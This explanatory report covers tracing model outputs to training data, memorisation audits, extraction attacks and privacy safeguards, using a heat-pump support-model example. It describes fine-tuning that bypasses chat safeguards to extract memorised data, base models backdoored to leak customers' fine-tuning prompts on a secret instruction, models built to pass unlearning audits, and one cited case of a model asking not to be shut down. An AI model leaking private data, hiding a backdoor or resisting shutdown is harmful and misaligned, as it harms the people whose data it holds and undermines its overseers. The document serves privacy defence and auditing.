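*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the paper's gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them for one more step.

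### An output that shares an idea but no wording

Suppose a model's training data includes the engineer's private draft of a service bulletin, which reads, "The control board keeps an old sensor reading through a short outage because its capacitor stays charged. Hold reset for ten seconds before restoring power." When a competitor's technician asks the model why pumps fail after power cuts, it answers, "Leftover electricity can preserve stale measurements. Drain the controller fully, then switch the mains back on." It is hard to tell whether the idea came from the draft. The dispute over mathematicians' unpublished drafts raises the same difficulty.

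OLMoTrace would return some documents, perhaps home-repair pages that contain "switch the mains back on", but not the draft. The draft and the output share only the word "the", and the tool discards that match because it lies inside longer matches from other documents.

A search by meaning, which compares embeddings, might rank the draft first, but an ordinary embedding search would give it the same score whether the model had trained on it fifty times or never. Even *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which compares texts using the model's own internal representations, claims only that the texts it finds are similar.

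Influence scores could in principle find the draft. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the answer, and they included a story about a computer pleading with its crew to stay and another about a man struggling to survive in a desert. But influence fell to almost nothing when a training text put the phrases related to the answer before those related to the prompt. A draft that described the fix before the power cut might therefore get a low score.

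The scores are also noisy, partly because training itself is random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that the same dataset can produce different models, depending on the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose that removing the draft lowers the answer's log probability by 0.02 on average, while repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. To separate the effect from zero by two standard errors, the firm would need n runs with the draft and n without it, where

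0.02 = 2 × 0.1 × √(2/n)

This gives n = 200, or 400 training runs for one record and one answer.

With so much noise, the choice of method can decide the result. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two records another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods. Between different types, it passed 65 per cent only when they paired word overlap with embeddings. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. The firm and its accuser could avoid this by agreeing on a method before either sees any scores.

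Even a perfect search wouldn't rule out independent discovery, because the model could have combined public texts about capacitors, controllers and stale readings. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the full model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that the data supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences failed on only 261 of those. Some of the other 400 or so may reflect lucky guesses from a list of possible answers, or sentences that the filter missed. But a model can evidently give a correct answer without training on a sentence that states it.

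A better test would measure the idea instead of one wording of it. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on a chosen behaviour, which here could be the tendency to recommend draining the controller. If the firm can retrain the model a few times, it can sample many answers from versions trained with and without the draft. If removing the draft cut the share of answers recommending draining from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, that would be strong evidence that the draft mattered. A fall from 30 to 28 per cent would suggest that the model could have reached the idea without it. But if Dana's ticket contains the same fix, removing only the draft might change nothing, even though the model learned the idea from the firm's data. The firm would have to find and remove every record that contains the fix.

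### Synthetic data and chains of models

Tracing is even harder when the answer comes from model C in the lineage example, which trained only on sample conversations rewritten from model B's rollouts. Text matching and influence scores can point to one of those conversations, but not to Dana's original.

A lineage graph can supply the missing steps and show the firm which path to examine. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) argues that without such a graph, several different histories would fit the same stored record, and the firm could not use an attribution score to tell which was true. To measure the conversation's influence on C along that path, the firm would have to retrain B without the conversation, generate new rollouts, rewrite them and train C again. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) identifies the same problem inside a single RL run, where removing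 one record also changes the data that the model generates afterwards. An estimate that keeps the logged rollouts fixed misses this part of the effect.

Tracing an output to a teacher model is easier than tracing it to a single training record. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compared recurring sentence structures in a model's output with those of possible teacher models. Using text alone, they consistently identified the teacher, even after the student had further preference training and RL. An outsider could use such a test to show that C learned from B, but not to find out whose tickets B had trained on.

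### Who can run these methods

Anyone with the complete training data can search its text, even without the model's weights. Influence methods usually need the weights and either the training data or its stored gradients. Dana has neither the weights nor the training data for a closed model.

Open models let outsiders do much more. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers sampled 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and estimated their influence on four benchmarks. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents from the literature category. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. Ai2 (2026) also describes how the company Goodfire investigated why preference training had made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests. It traced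 part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't, then tested changes to the data. Both teams studied broad behaviours that many records support, which are easier to trace than one answer to one ticket.

A closed developer could offer a search tool to outsiders, but Liu and colleagues note that their own tool can expose personal information in the training data. Showing only the highlighted phrases and hiding the documents wouldn't fully solve this. Someone could still check whether Dana's ticket was in the data by asking the model to repeat a sentence from it and seeing whether the tool highlighted that sentence.

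*DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model to name the dataset behind an answer, using tags that the developer adds to the training data. A user could then ask the model for a source without having access to the data. The tags identify datasets, not individual records, so Dana might learn that an answer drew on "support tickets" but not whether it drew on hers.

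## Why a model can pass an audit and still leak

Before releasing its support model, the heat-pump firm runs a memorisation audit. Its testers send 3,000 prompts, search the answers for customers' phone numbers and find none. This result puts an upper bound on how often the model leaks, but only for similar prompts, the same number of samples and the same rule for what counts as a match. The weights could still hold Dana's number, and a different prompt or a later round of training could cause the model to output it.

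### How much a clean result rules out

Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn test prompt produces a leak that the testers would recognise. As with the earlier sample of 200 tickets, the upper limit is the p at which all the trials, if independent, would still come back clean 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If an audit finds no leaks in n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a product that receives 50,000 similar prompts a month would still leak about 50 times a month.

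The limit is weaker if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 prompts and sampled each one 100 times. Even if 9.5 per cent of all such prompts leaked every time, a set of 30 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. A strict matching rule also weakens the limit. If the search detects only one leak in five, perhaps because the model often spells out the digits as words, the limit on actual leaks rises to 0.5 per cent. A looser rule, such as comparing meanings, as Barbero and colleagues did, catches more leaks but also more coincidental matches.

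Results from random trials put no upper bound on how often an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately can succeed. Suppose one possible prompt in a million makes the model recite Dana's number every time. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it succeeds on every attempt. Probabilistic extraction can measure how often a prompt produces a rare output, but only if the testers already have that prompt. The firm can pay specialists to search for such prompts, but if they find none, this shows only that they couldn't find one with the time and tools they had.

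### Training that hides text without removing it

Developers train chat models to answer as assistants, and assistants rarely recite documents. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this training removes memorised text or only keeps it out of ordinary answers in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. In late 2023 and early 2024 they prompted GPT-3.5, a model then behind ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They found that 0.02 per cent of its output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. For a related model without the chat training, the figure was 0.85 per cent. The difference could mean that the chat model had memorised less, or that chat training had hidden what it had memorised.

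To find out, the researchers used 1,000 example texts to fine-tune chat models to continue a text instead of holding a conversation. They then sent 1,000 prompts to each model and ignored any passage that came from the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least one copied passage, for the more effective of two sets of examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
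|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 20.46% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 3.71% |

Llama-2-Chat leaked nothing in 1,000 trials, which puts an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on its leak rate. After fine-tuning, its leak rate was twelve times that limit. The limit was correct for the released model and the type of prompt tested, but it didn't apply once fine-tuning had changed the weights. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the copied passages, so the model must have learned them earlier.

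Chat training may still remove some memorized text. The original Llama 2, without chat training, copied text in 9.64 per cent of its outputs, compared with 3.71 per cent for the chat model after fine-tuning. The difference could be text that chat training erased or text that the fine-tuning failed to bring back, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It also undercounts private data. The researchers could confirm a passage only if it appeared in their public collection, so a customer's ticket would have counted as original writing.

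OpenAI has since blocked a prompt that Nasr and colleagues used in another attack, and all of these models are now old. But more recent products still leak. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted text from copyrighted books despite safeguards in the models and the software around them. GPT-4.1 was more resistant than others. In one case, extracting text from it took about 20 times as many attempts, and it eventually refused to continue. An audit that made only a few attempts could have found no leak from it.

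### Later training that brings data back

A routine update can have a similar effect to a firm attacking its own model. Zhang and Mireshghallah used RL to train three chat models on 1,052 short factual questions that contained no email addresses or other personal details. Before and after the training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people from the Enron emails, excluding addresses with an obvious pattern such as firstname.surname. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before RL and 74 afterwards.

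When asked to list any Enron addresses it knew, with no names in the prompt, the model gave 50 real addresses before RL and 83 afterwards. About 82 per cent of the addresses it listed were real both times, and its refusal rate stayed at 8.78 per cent. A firm that checked only refusals and general ability after an update would probably have missed the increase.

The rise to 0.370 somewhat overstates the effect because it comes from the checkpoint with the highest recall. One control is also weaker than it looks. The researchers asked for the addresses of 100 invented people and got no matches, but the invented addresses contained arbitrary two-digit numbers that a guess would almost never hit. The model could have become better at guessing real addresses and still scored zero on this control. The steady 82 per cent is better evidence, since more guessing should have produced more false addresses.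 The experiment covers one collection and one type of personal detail.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether earlier exposure matters. They trained small models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which lowered the models' recall of the addresses. Next they fine-tuned each model on 50 pairs it had generated itself, without supplying any true addresses. Across six models, this recovered 6 to 21 more addresses per hundred.

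The best control applied exactly the same update to two versions of GPT-2 Medium. The version that had trained on the 100 target addresses went from 42 correct answers to 63. The version that had not trained on them stayed at 13, all of which it presumably guessed from patterns. Only the models' earlier training differed, so the update must have made the addresses learned then easier to retrieve. When the generated pairs were all for other people, the version trained on the target addresses still got 57 right.

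The method worked much less well when no pattern linked the name in each pair to its answer. It also recovered almost nothing after unlearning, which trains a model to suppress chosen records. Recall rose from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent in one test and stayed at 32.0 per cent in another. This kind of update may not bring back Dana's phone number, which has no connection to her name, but her work email address is at greater risk.

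A test of the current model can't settle what an update will do, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its answer to an input x is

answer = a × b × x

Suppose a model with weights a and b answers an input x with a × b × x. The answer is always 0 if both weights are 0, and also if a is 0 and b is 5, so no set of prompts can tell these two models apart. If each is then trained for one step, with a step size of 0.1, on an example where x is 1 and the correct answer is 1, the first model doesn't change, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, which is 0. In the second model, a rises to 0.5 and the answer becomes 2.5 × x.

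Bakman and colleagues trained language models to behave like the second toy model. The models passed a standard test of whether they had forgotten certain records, then leaked those records after a single training step on harmless data. This proves that a model can have such a weakness even when no prompt reveals it, but not that ordinary training often creates one. The researchers conclude that anyone certifying a model has to examine its weights, the method of updating it, or its behaviour after an update.

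Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce long memorized passages. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data. The longest output matched more than 460 consecutive words of the original. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced passages by other authors.

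Because Llama-3.1-405B is an open model, the researchers could compare successive stages of its training. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in runs matching text somewhere in the model's outputs. Coverage was 92.0 per cent for the base model, fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent after training to follow instructions, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent after the fine-tuning on summaries. These results seem to be strong evidence that instruction training only hid the books, though that depends on what the coverage measure counts.

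### Cooper's objections

Everyone in this debate accepts that fine-tuning can reveal older training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls this well established, and he helped write the study of ChatGPT that demonstrated it. He also accepts the passages of several hundred words as genuine extraction, but he objects to the headline result of Liu and colleagues, that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book.

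That percentage includes any run of five or more words that appears both in the book and in one of 100 outputs for each passage. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter runs can match by chance. Cooper gives "two cups on the table" as a phrase that a model could write without having memorised anything. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, he found coverage between 20 and 51 per cent, but no output that matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

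The prompts could also supply part of the answer. Each summary was about half as long as the original passage and kept its events in order, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the names and details in the summary. The researchers discounted exact five-word overlaps with the prompt, but this doesn't exclude phrases that the model reassembled from scattered words. Cooper wanted them to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the models can't have memorised.

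In a November 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues partly answer this by comparing each book with outputs written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1 per cent, compared with 35.2 and 48.5 per cent in the main experiments, so coincidence alone can't explain the main results. But a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the tested book's names and events, so this control can't measure how much the prompts helped. They also report almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its passage and the longest run the models produced. This supports the evidence from long runs, but Cooper's doubts concern the short ones. The long passages are good evidence that the weights held parts of these books, but how much of each book they held remains uncertain.

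Cooper also complains that the paper doesn't report the cost of its experiments, which he estimates at about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. Nasr and colleagues spent less than $300 on theirs. Both sets of experiments show what a model can reveal, but far more people could afford the cheaper attack.

His most useful distinction for the heat-pump firm is between data from earlier training and data in the latest fine-tuning set. The experiments with ChatGPT, the Enron addresses and the novels all recovered text that the models had learned before the researchers fine-tuned them, so they are not evidence that a support model will reproduce the tickets it was just trained on. The firm has to test that separately by prompting the model with those tickets.

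The firm should also check whether training on the tickets has made the base model's older training data easier to extract. This is harder because the firm usually has no copy of that data to search.

If the firm fine-tunes the support model again on new repair manuals, or sells the weights to a distributor who does, Dana's ticket moves from the latest training set to the earlier data. The new training might then cause the model to reveal the ticket, even though the manuals never mention her. The experiment in *Sleeping Secrets* is the closest to this case because its models learned the addresses in a separate stage before the later updates.

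### Base models altered to reveal customers' data

A developer can release a model that leaks by accident, or build the leak in deliberately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that a provider can alter an open model before release so that it later reveals the prompts a customer used to fine-tune it. The provider needs only ordinary chat access to the customer's finished model. In realistic conditions, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word. When they also knew the prompts' opening words, they recovered 94.9 per cent. In the heat-pump example, the fine-tuning prompts would include Dana's message.

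Ordinary tests did not reveal the alteration. An altered model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.5 on a general knowledge test, against 71.3 for the unaltered version, and was slightly better at following instructions. After fine-tuning both versions, the researchers asked them in plain English to repeat their training prompts. The altered model revealed 6.2 per cent of the prompts and the unaltered one 4.6 per cent, a difference an auditor could easily overlook. But when given an instruction known only to the provider, the altered model revealed 35.9 per cent. An auditor has almost no chance of finding such an instruction by random testing.

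Someone other than the original developer can tamper with a model. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads the altered copy for others to use. In almost all the paper's tests, fine-tuning the altered copy left private data easier to extract or to identify as training data, while the model remained useful. Both teams altered the models themselves, so their work shows that such attacks are possible, but not that any popular model has been altered this way.

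The firm should therefore choose a base model partly by its source. It can download the model from the original developer and compare the file's hash with the published hash. This detects changes made by others, but a dishonest developer would publish the hash of the altered file. Good benchmark scores don't help with that risk, so the firm has to rely on the developer's reputation and on evidence about the developer's training process. The firm should also check which words its fine-tuning software counts in the loss, because Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a common default setting that trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers.

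### What an audit report should state

Dana can learn very little from a report that the model "passed a privacy audit." To judge the result, she or a regulator needs to know what access the testers had, which prompts they sent, how many samples they took, what they counted as a match, and whether they tested the model again after further training. The heat-pump firm's report might contain these entries.

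| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Support model, release 4, with the hash of its weights and the source of its base model |
| Access | Testers could sample answers and read token probabilities |
| Prompts | 3,000 randomly chosen tickets, each cut off just before the phone number |
| Samples | One random sample per prompt, at the settings customers use |
| Matching rule | All ten digits in the right order; the search ignored spaces and did not look for paraphrases |
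| Comparison | The same test on the base model and on tickets held out of training |
| Result | No matches; 95 per cent upper limit of 0.1 per cent for prompts of this type |
| Deliberate attacks | Three specialists searched for two weeks and found no leak; this sets no upper limit |
| Further training | Testers repeated the audit after one supervised update and one RL update, both on harmless data |

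According to the entry on matching, the audit searched only for digits, so it could not have found the unpublished reset-button fix. The entry on access matters because an attacker may have more access than the testers did. If the firm plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to fine-tune them, and an audit done only through the chat window would leave out the most serious risk.

Li and colleagues recommend testing both the released model and customised versions of it. The updates used to customise it should resemble those customers will make, and the report should give their data, method and length, because the result covers only the updates tested. As a control, testers can apply the same updates to a model that never trained on the tickets. If both models then produce the same number of correct phone numbers, the testers have found no sign that the updates made the support model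 reveal ticket data again. If the support model produces more, its original audit missed information from the tickets that its weights still held.

The report should also state what would make its findings out of date. If the firm fine-tunes the model on new manuals in March, an audit from January no longer describes the model its customers are using.

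## Safeguards and how well they work

To protect Dana's number, the heat-pump firm can remove the ticket or the number from the data, limit how much any one ticket changes the weights, train the finished model to withhold personal details, or check each answer before a customer sees it. All of these have drawbacks, and most protect phone numbers much better than they protect the engineer's unpublished fix.

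### Before training: exclusion, deduplication and masking

A model can't memorise a ticket it never trained on, so leaving the ticket out of the training data is the strongest safeguard, if the firm finds every copy and rewrite. If Dana asks for deletion after training, the firm has to remove them all and retrain from a model that never trained on any of them.

Retraining protects Dana but can expose other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They extracted what they could with 25,000 fixed prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and retrained. The new model gave out addresses that the first had not, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts extracted nothing. Deleting a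 random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained on the unchanged data gave out fewer new addresses, so random differences between runs don't explain the effect. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283, and the original addresses became easier to extract. The firm should therefore repeat its audit after every large deletion or addition.

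Deduplication takes little compute and requires no knowledge of where the data came from. Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. But deduplication leaves Dana's number in all her tickets, because the tickets aren't duplicates of each other.

Masking replaces personal details with labels. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It classifies every token as ordinary text or as part of a name, address, email address, phone number, private web address, private date, account number or secret such as a password. OpenAI (2026) reports in its model card that, on a large synthetic benchmark, the filter found 98 per cent of the tokens in personal details, and 94 per cent of the tokens it masked were masked correctly.

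The filter's results depend heavily on context. In OpenAI's own stress tests, it found 92 per cent of phone numbers when words such as "my home landline number" came before them, 57 per cent when the words came after, and 32 per cent when the numbers stood alone, as they might in an email signature. Even at 92 per cent, the filter would miss about 800 numbers in a file of 10,000 tickets with one number each.

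Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 benchmarks. In English customer-support messages, it found 84 per cent of the personal details, but only 46 per cent of what it masked was on the benchmark's list of personal details. Its F1 score, which combines missed details and mistaken masking and is 1 at best, was 0.92 for phone numbers but only 0.39 for names. For names in news and encyclopaedia text, it scored 0.40 in English and below 0.04 in Persian and Ukrainian. The scores on news and encyclopaedia text may be too pessimistic, because such text presumably names many public figures, whom the filter should not mask. OpenAI measured scores of about 0.9 for Russian and Arabic using invented private details.

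The firm can improve on this by labelling some of its own tickets. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of a set of medical and legal questions raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96. Older tools that rely mostly on fixed rules are a poor substitute. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, reports that Microsoft's Presidio found 7 per cent of the most sensitive details, while two general-purpose language models found 74 and 77 per cent.

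Masked text may still identify its author, for example if it mentions a pump that only one household in a village has. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies agents that use web searches to re-identify people in anonymised text.

### Differential privacy, step by step

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, repeats these steps throughout the run:

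1. The software includes each ticket in the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each ticket and shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

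The clipping rule is

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

If C is 1 and Dana's unusual ticket has a gradient of length 5, the software divides the gradient by 5. Removing her ticket then changes the sum by at most 1, whatever she wrote, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

Each update still reveals a little, so another program, called an accountant, calculates the total over the run. This total depends on the sampling probability, σ and the number of updates. In the experiments in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026), a run of 50 updates needed a σ of 0.484, and a run of 100 needed 0.520 to stay within the same total.

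Two numbers, ε and δ, express that total. Let D be the firm's tickets, D′ the same tickets with one added or removed, M the random training procedure, and O any set of models it could produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and O,

Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

A small ε means that training produces nearly the same range of models with or without the ticket. δ allows for rare failures. Developers set it well below one divided by the number of records, because a program that published each ticket in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

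The definition limits every membership test. Take O to be all the models for which a test would flag Dana's ticket. The left side is then the test's true positive rate and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If a test has a 1 per cent false positive rate and δ is negligible, an ε of 1 limits its detection rate to 2.7 per cent. At ε = 8, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a common choice for language models, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of 2,981 per cent, which has no effect. Applying the definition to the models that the test doesn't flag gives a limit of 99.97 per cent. Real tests may detect much less than that, but an ε of 8 doesn't guarantee it.

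An ε of 8 still protects long random strings. Suppose Dana's number appears in only one ticket, so a model trained without that ticket has a one in ten million chance of producing the number in a thousand attempts. Training on the ticket makes the chance at most 2,981 times as high, or 0.03 per cent, plus δ. A common surname doesn't get this protection, because a model may well guess it without training on the ticket.

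The guarantee also survives later training, as long as that training doesn't use the private data again. This is an advantage over methods that only suppress an answer, because a routine update can undo the suppression.

Training with differential privacy usually makes a model less capable. *DP-SelFT* (2026) says that private fine-tuning still often performs substantially worse than ordinary fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorisation, but its developers acknowledge that the model is still less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

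### Protecting a record and protecting a person

The guarantee covers whatever unit the software clips. If that unit is a ticket and Dana sent k tickets, her own guarantee is roughly kε, and δ grows too. With an ε of 1 per ticket, five tickets give an ε of 5. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the cap on an attack's true positive rate was about 2.7 per cent for one ticket, but for five it is e⁵ (about 148) times 1 per cent, which is too high to be useful. Someone who contributed hundreds of tickets has almost no guarantee, though more exact accounting for DP-SGD improves on this simple rule.

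*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how uneven the protection can be. In its Enron data, the median sender had written 2 emails, but one had written 5,049. The paper tests two remedies. The first keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to cover all k. The second samples people instead of records, averages the gradients of several records from each person, and clips that average.

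Both remedies have drawbacks. With up to ten emails per sender, the first raised a small GPT-2 model's perplexity from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1 (lower is better). *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns that the loss in performance can be especially large when the data comes from few people, which is likely at a small firm.

Some privacy guarantees cover units smaller than a document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out that VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection.

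Ownership can also be unclear, since a support conversation belongs to both Dana and the engineer. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes using a graph to connect each shared record to all its owners, and an algorithm to select examples so that nobody exceeds the limit. This protects people only as contributors, so Dana's guarantee doesn't cover her number if her neighbour writes it in his own ticket.

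### Differential privacy in reinforcement learning

RL makes it harder to choose what to clip. In GRPO, each attempt's reward affects the advantages of the other attempts at the same task. If the software clipped eight attempts separately, removing one task could change the summed gradient by up to eight times the clipping limit. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the gradients from all attempts at a task and clip the result once, so the task counts as one record regardless of the number of attempts. Their October 2026 paper gives what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for RLVR.

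They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at ε = 8. Its accuracy rose from 49.1 to 51.6 per cent on competition mathematics and from 70.7 to 74.3 per cent on school mathematics. These gains were 85 and 90 per cent of those in comparable runs without privacy, but on common-sense questions the model kept only 45 per cent of the gain. Tightening ε to 1 lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by about 0.6 percentage points, which is encouraging because an ε of 1 gives a meaningful cap.

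However, these results come from one small model that had little room to improve on the mathematics tasks, and about half of its improvement on competition mathematics came from putting answers in the required format. The researchers did not test the private model with a membership attack, which they leave to future work. They also stress that the guarantee covers a task, not a person. That difference could be large for agents. If Dana's ticket appears in the search results of 50 tasks, a guarantee for one task doesn't protect the ticket.

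*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes applying differential privacy only to the reward model when training on human preferences. The guarantee for the raters' judgments then extends to the main model, but private prompts used in the later RL would need their own protection. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead applies differential privacy to the whole process. On a task of writing positive film reviews, its model received an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best model without privacy.

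### Four safeguards on hospital and financial documents

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy, regularisation, unlearning and preference training on documents whose personal details appeared only in the inputs. They used three datasets:

- About 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorted into 52 types.
- 2,553 German pathology reports, which it turned into structured records.
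- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which it wrote follow-up plans. The researchers masked any personal details in the plans before training.

They mainly fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with a memory-saving form of LoRA, and compared it with six other models of up to 12 billion parameters. To test for leaks, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, and sometimes also the name's first letter.

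On the financial documents, fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate only from 10.0 to 11.3 per cent. The synthetic data reuses names such as John Doe, which helps explain the high starting rate. The most likely completions of the pathology reports contained no correct names before or after fine-tuning. On the discharge summaries, the rise from 25 to 91 correct completions described earlier came from one of five training runs, and the other four ended between 29 and 36. Across all types of personal detail, correct completions fell from 2,115 to 1,709, mainly because the fine-tuned model stopped producing postcodes.

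How often a name appeared explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Repetition had a strong effect in the experiments with planted email addresses, but those addresses were in the answers, whereas the names in a letterhead don't help the model write a follow-up plan.

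Extraction rose sharply as the opening grew from 25 to 50 tokens. In the financial documents, the models leaked more in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. Larger models completed more names even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning lowered the count in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models. Increasing the rank of the LoRA matrices eightfold left the number of correct completions at 40 but raised the number of different names from 17 to 23.

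The regularisation method adds a penalty on personal details during fine-tuning. The unlearning method, UnDial, lowers the finished model's scores for the tokens it should forget and trains the model towards the adjusted scores. The preference-training method uses DPO, with masked text as the preferred answer and the original text as the rejected one.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Discharge: task score | Discharge: names completed | Financial: accuracy | Financial: names completed |
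|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 | 12.1% | 3,402 |
| No safeguard | 0.719 | 45.6 | 87.2% | 3,601 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.701 | 27.3 | 74.8% | 3,563 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | 81.1% | 3,297 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 76.2% | 2,717 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 79.2% | 2,616 |

The figures for discharge summaries are averages over three to five runs, except those for regularisation and for the model before fine-tuning. The test on these summaries supplied the first letter of each name. The financial figures come from single runs, and the test did not supply the first letter.

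Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40 per cent, which matches the fall from 45.6 to 27.3 names. But the model completed 25 names before training on any of these summaries. Differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase above that baseline, and unlearning and preference training removed most of it. The size of the increase is uncertain, because one run produced much of it.

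On the financial documents, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and barely reduced the leaks. The researchers explain that it works record by record and ignores information that recurs across records, so a name like John Doe can still leak. On the small pathology dataset, it cut the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, even though the most likely completions contained no names for it to remove.

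Regularisation backfired on the discharge summaries. The model kept repeating a few names, so its 6,841 correct completions included only 142 different ones. The unlearning result for the financial documents is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 4,031 names for what appears to be the same setting, which is more than with no safeguard.

Preference training worked best on the largest model it was tried on, which had 8 billion parameters. It cut the number of names the model completed from 48 to 3 and lowered the task score from 0.74 to 0.70, while differential privacy left 50 names. But preference training teaches the model to write a mask where a name would go, so the name may remain in the weights.

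The ranking also depends on how testers sample. When they drew 32 random answers per name from the smallest model, they counted 733 correct names after preference training, 849 with no safeguard and 1,109 with differential privacy.

### Blocking matches at output

An output filter compares each answer with the training text, or with a list of private details, and blocks any match. It is the quickest fix after a leak because the firm doesn't have to retrain the model. But it doesn't change the weights, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter.

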